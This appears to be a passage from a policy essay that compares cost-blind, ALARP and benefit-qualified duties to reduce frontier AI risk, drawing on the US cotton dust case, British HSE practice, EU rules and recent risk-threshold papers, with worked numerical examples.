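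Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", which can permanently disable mill workers. At least 35,000 current and former workers had its most disabling form. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in yarn manufacturing to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air, with looser limits for other work. It expected about 13% of yarn workers to develop at least the mildest grade of the disease at that level, compared with 25% at the industry's proposed limit of 500 micrograms. OSHA estimated the total cost to industry at $656.5m.

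The industry argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The Court disagreed by five votes to three. It relied on dictionaries to define "feasible" as "capable of being done". It held that Congress had already struck the balance by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that make it unachievable. It added that Congress uses specific language when it wants an agency to compare costs with benefits, and gave "unreasonable risk" as an example. New York's legislature used nearly the same phrase in its original rule on frontier models.

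A year later, in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC, the federal commission that decides disputes over workplace safety citations, went slightly further. The commissioners noted that their own precedent required them to weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether controls were economically feasible. But they read the Supreme Court as holding that "feasible" precludes such weighing, not just that it doesn't require it.

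Several limits remained:

- **Technology.** OSHA had rejected a union proposal for 100 micrograms because the industry was not technically capable of achieving it.
- **Economic feasibility.** OSHA also had to find that the industry could bear the cost. The dispute on this point was about whether the standard threatened the industry's economic viability, which is a much higher bar than whether it was worth the money.
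- **Significant risk.** Under a ruling from the year before, OSHA first had to show that the risk was significant. After that ruling it deleted rules that automatically set exposure to carcinogens at the lowest feasible level.
- **Pointless measures.** The Court suggested that if one respirator protected a worker as well as five, the Act might stop OSHA from insisting on five.

The duty therefore ignored cost unless the industry's survival was in doubt. A similar rule for frontier AI would make a large developer pay for the €50m monitoring system, since that sum would not threaten its survival. The requirement to show significant risk would be harder to meet. OSHA had data linking dust levels to disease among workers, whereas the only evidence on the monitoring system is expert guesses that vary a hundredfold.

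Although OSHA did not weigh costs against benefits, it still needed cost figures to judge economic feasibility, and it relied on the industry for them. A research institute working for OSHA estimated that engineering controls in textile mills would cost $1.1bn, while the industry's experts estimated $543m. OSHA chose the lower figure, although that estimate assumed weaker dust limits for some operations. One of the industry's experts had testified that his information was confidential: "You can only take my word for the figures." The Court accepted that OSHA had acted reasonably with the evidence it could get.

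The American duty also differs from "as far as possible". OSHA set a numerical limit that employers had to meet, so they did not have to decide for themselves when they had done everything feasible.

### The case for weighing cost

Without a number like OSHA's, a frontier developer under a cost-blind duty has no obvious place to stop. Suppose the yearly chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and each extra layer of monitoring costs €50m a year and halves the remaining risk. The first layer cuts the yearly chance by 0.00005, which just meets the break-even test. ALARP with a factor of 10 lowers the threshold to 0.000005, so the developer must add the fourth layer, which cuts the chance by about 0.000006, but not the fifth, which cuts it by about 0.000003. Under a cost-blind duty, the developer must keep adding layers as long as they work.

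A developer can always avoid a model's risks by not building it. Senator Peter Dominick worried about the same problem when Congress debated the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. He warned that a literal duty to remove every risk could close every business in the country, and that the surest way to eliminate a danger would often be "the prohibition of the occupation itself". Congress kept the phrase "to the extent feasible" in the Act partly to meet that concern. Anyone who wants a duty to reduce frontier AI risk whatever the cost has to say whether abandoning or delaying a model counts as a safety measure. If it does, the duty may amount to a ban, but if it doesn't, the developer is allowed to release a very dangerous model after doing everything else it can.

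Another objection is that developers will weigh costs anyway and hide that they did, as some advice to medical device companies seemed to encourage. A frontier developer could reject an expensive safeguard and record that it was "not technically mature". Under ALARP, the developer has to write down the safeguard's cost and its own estimate of the risk. A regulator can dispute both, so a bad estimate is easier to correct than a hidden trade-off.

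Finally, money and people assigned to a tiny risk are not available for a larger one. The textile industry made this argument in the cotton dust case, warning of a serious misallocation of resources for worker safety. The U.S. Supreme Court did not reject the argument, but thought it was more relevant to choosing which hazards to regulate than to setting the standard for a particular hazard.

The argument is stronger for frontier AI when engineers are scarce than when money is. If a developer has twenty engineers who can build safeguards, and two projects each need all of them, it should start with the one that removes more risk. A duty to reduce the total risk as far as possible would probably lead to the same choice, but a duty that applies to each risk separately gives no order of priority. Where money is the constraint, €50m could save 25 lives a year elsewhere if preventing a death there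 costs €2m, but a developer that is excused from buying a safeguard will not give the money to hospitals and is more likely to spend it on a larger model.

### Fraser and Bello y Villarino's case for ALARP

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote about high-risk systems under the Commission's draft AI Act, not frontier models, but their argument for ALARP depends on rare and grave harms.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that risk management has to stop somewhere. Under "as far as possible", companies in practice stop at the state of the art, which industry and standards bodies set without having to justify it to the public. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would have companies give reasons for where they stop, based on costs, benefits and the size of the risk. They accept that this has to fit the precautionary principle, which favours caution when a new technology poses uncertain risks. A break-even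 test, which weighs cost and risk equally, would not fit it. Risk must therefore weigh more than cost, and uncertainty must count in favour of more protection.

In their view, the test of gross disproportion already does this. Citing HSE's principles for inspectors, they add that, at least in some quarters, the permitted disproportion follows an "exponential scale", so that the greater the risk, the more a company must be willing to spend for each unit of risk removed. They say AI has a "fat tail" of low-probability, high-gravity risks, where extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A test that requires more as the stakes rise would suit such risks well. They think "as far as technically feasible" is workable only if other parts of the law soften it, whereas ALARP has the practical advantage that risk managers already understand it.

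HSE's own use of ALARP gives them some support. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, its detailed ALARP guidance is for unusual work where good practice is not yet established, or where there is a risk of disaster, such as at petrochemical and nuclear sites. Frontier AI fits both descriptions.

One difficulty is that "risk" can mean either expected loss or severity. A weekly accident that costs about €20,000 and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing €1 trillion both have an expected loss of about €1m a year. If the disproportion factor rises with expected loss, it is the same for both, and ALARP gives the catastrophe no special treatment. The argument works only if the factor rises with severity. British practice is unclear on this. HSE's high factor for an unlikely chemical explosion suggests that severity counts, but a very unlikely catastrophe might instead get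 the lower factor that is customary for low risks to the public.

The British factors also stop at around 10. For the monitoring system, a factor of 100 would lower the threshold to 0.0000005, which is still inside the experts' range. ALARP would require the system on every estimate only if the factor reached 500. The developer would then have to spend €500 to prevent €1 of expected loss, and the duty would differ little from one that ignores cost. A rising factor makes ALARP more cautious, but it cannot make up for not knowing *d*.

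ALARP also works best where regulators can rely on established good practice instead of calculations. Frontier AI has little such practice, so a regulator would depend more on calculations in a field where their inputs are least reliable.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves raise a further objection, which they call strong. A judgement about acceptable risk involves values as well as facts, and technologists would have to make it before anyone has used the system. Even courts, which have the authority to weigh competing interests, find such judgements hard. The two authors think the objection can be overcome if regulators give detailed guidance and affected groups have a say. That seems right, but it makes ALARP depend on how well the regulator applies it.

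The timing of the assessment also matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In industries such as aerospace, engineers develop this argument from the start of design until the system is retired, but much of the work on frontier AI focuses on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. This could distort an ALARP assessment, because some cheap measures are available only early on. For example, a developer might limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons by changing how it is trained. If the developer first considers the problem a week before release, it may have only expensive options left, and it can then argue that they cost too much. A regulator should therefore compare the risk with what prevention would have cost if the developer had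 started in time.

### What if the possible loss has no clear limit?

The €1 trillion in the example is as uncertain as *d*. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that most human projects have bounded results. A bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, and engineers can estimate the worst case reasonably well. Leading AI developers, by contrast, discuss scenarios as extreme as human extinction, and people disagree heavily about them.

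If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, and each death were valued at €2m, the loss would be €16,000 trillion. Even on the lowest estimate of *d*, the monitoring system would then prevent an expected loss of €1.6bn a year, 32 times its cost. Break-even analysis would therefore require the system on every estimate. The choice between the three duties would not affect whether the system was required, and the dispute would instead be about whether a one-in-ten-million change in the chance of extinction is a real estimate or an arbitrary small number.

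If the loss counts as infinite, the calculation breaks down, because any safeguard that reduced the risk at all would be worth any expense. Feakins and colleagues see ALARP as a way round the seemingly infinite severity of some frontier risks. It can help if regulators use it mainly to ask which further safeguards exist and what a competent developer would do. Applying it as a formula would not solve the problem, because the test is whether a cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss.

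### Do benefits count when outsiders bear the risk?

Some safeguards make a model less useful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino compare them to a speed limit of five kilometres an hour, which would prevent many deaths but destroy most of the value of cars. A benefit-qualified duty, like the one in the MDR, would let a developer leave out such a safeguard.

In medicine, it makes sense to weigh risks against benefits in large part because the patient who might die if an infusion pump fails is usually the one it is treating. A frontier model, however, can harm people who have never used it. Suppose a filter that blocks detailed questions about viruses costs researchers €300m a year in lost help and lowers the yearly chance of a €1 trillion pandemic by 1 in 10,000, which is worth €100m. Under a benefit-qualified duty that compares only total costs and benefits, the developer would not have to install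 the filter. The researchers and the developer would keep most of the gain, while everyone else would face a higher chance of a pandemic and have no say in it.

Outsiders do gain something, since research can produce vaccines that anyone can use. One answer is to count only the benefits that reach the people exposed to the risk. If €60m of the €300m reaches the general public, the filter's protection is worth more than the benefit lost, and the developer has to install it. This is fairer, but it depends on forecasts of how far research will spread, which the developer again makes. A device manufacturer has to support its claims with clinical evidence, but a developer that says its next model will cure diseases can offer mostly predictions. If the regulator accepts them, almost any delay will seem to cause deaths.

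The comparison is easier where AI replaces an existing method. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies ALARP to complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical engineering. It includes a model's downstream benefits in the risk assessment so that an operator can compare alternatives. An operator with an established method can compare the new model with it. A general model that millions of people use for different purposes has no similar baseline.

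A narrower qualifier might suit frontier AI better. It would follow the Commission's rule for tattoo lasers and similar products, which lets manufacturers omit a safety measure only if it would worsen the overall residual risk. Under that rule, a developer could refuse to block all questions about computer security if the block would stop hospitals from fixing their systems and so make attacks more damaging. It could not refuse merely because the block would make the model less useful to customers or less profitable.

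### An absolute limit with a duty below it

None of the three duties sets an upper limit on risk on its own. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that under "as far as possible", a developer may do everything feasible and still be left with an intolerable risk. ALARP has the same gap, which the British tolerability framework fills. When HSE consulted on extending that framework beyond nuclear power, respondents accepted it as universally applicable, though few can have been thinking of anything like frontier AI.

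*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of an absolute limit on AI risk to different sources, namely humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI safety, and 16 developers made separate commitments, including to set thresholds for intolerable risk. An absolute limit is particularly appealing where outsiders bear the risk, because no benefit to the developer or its customers can justify exceeding it.

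The EU came close to combining a limit on risk with a duty to mitigate risk below that limit. Under the second draft of the Code of Practice, as quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer should not proceed if its safeguards do not keep risk below an unacceptable level, or if they do not appropriately mitigate risk already below that level. The final Code keeps the limit but probably not the duty.

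Suppose a regulator caps the yearly chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 for each model and applies ALARP with a factor of 10 below the cap. Two models could each use a €50m safeguard that lowers the chance by 0.000004:

| | Chance before | Chance after | Is the safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.000012 | 0.000008 | Yes, because the model would otherwise exceed the cap |
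| Model B | 0.000008 | 0.000004 | No, because the ALARP limit is €40m |

Model A's developer must pay for the safeguard or withhold the model, even if the price rises to €5bn. Model B's developer can refuse the safeguard at €50m but would have to install it at €40m. Cost is irrelevant above the cap, where the danger is greatest, and counts only once the public has a minimum of protection. Requiring developers to reduce risk below the cap regardless of cost would be stricter, but it would bring back the problem of deciding where to stop.

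A cap on each model's risk does not limit the total risk. If 20 models each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 5,000. The danger is greater if developers measure only the risk that their own model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this practice with mature industries, which mostly apply criteria such as ALARP against a stable baseline. Frontier developers use different baselines, which can shift as other models improve. Each new model may then seem to add little risk while the total climbs unnoticed. Somebody would have to set the cap with the models already in use in mind, and lower it as their number grew.

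Developers have so far done little to define such a cap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because its framework refers to "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk without defining either. It recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that testing capabilities does not necessarily replace estimating risk.

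Uncertainty would be a problem for a numerical cap, as it is for ALARP. If estimates of a model's total risk range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, nobody can say whether it meets a cap of 1 in 100,000. A regulator could require even the highest credible estimate to fall below the cap, but some models might then never reach the market. It could instead accept the developer's central estimate, but how well the cap protected the public would then depend on how accurate that estimate was. Scientific advice can narrow the range, but it cannot determine how much of the remaining uncertainty the public should bear. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote the Commission's view, from 2000, that judging an acceptable level of risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility". On that view, the developer should not set the cap.
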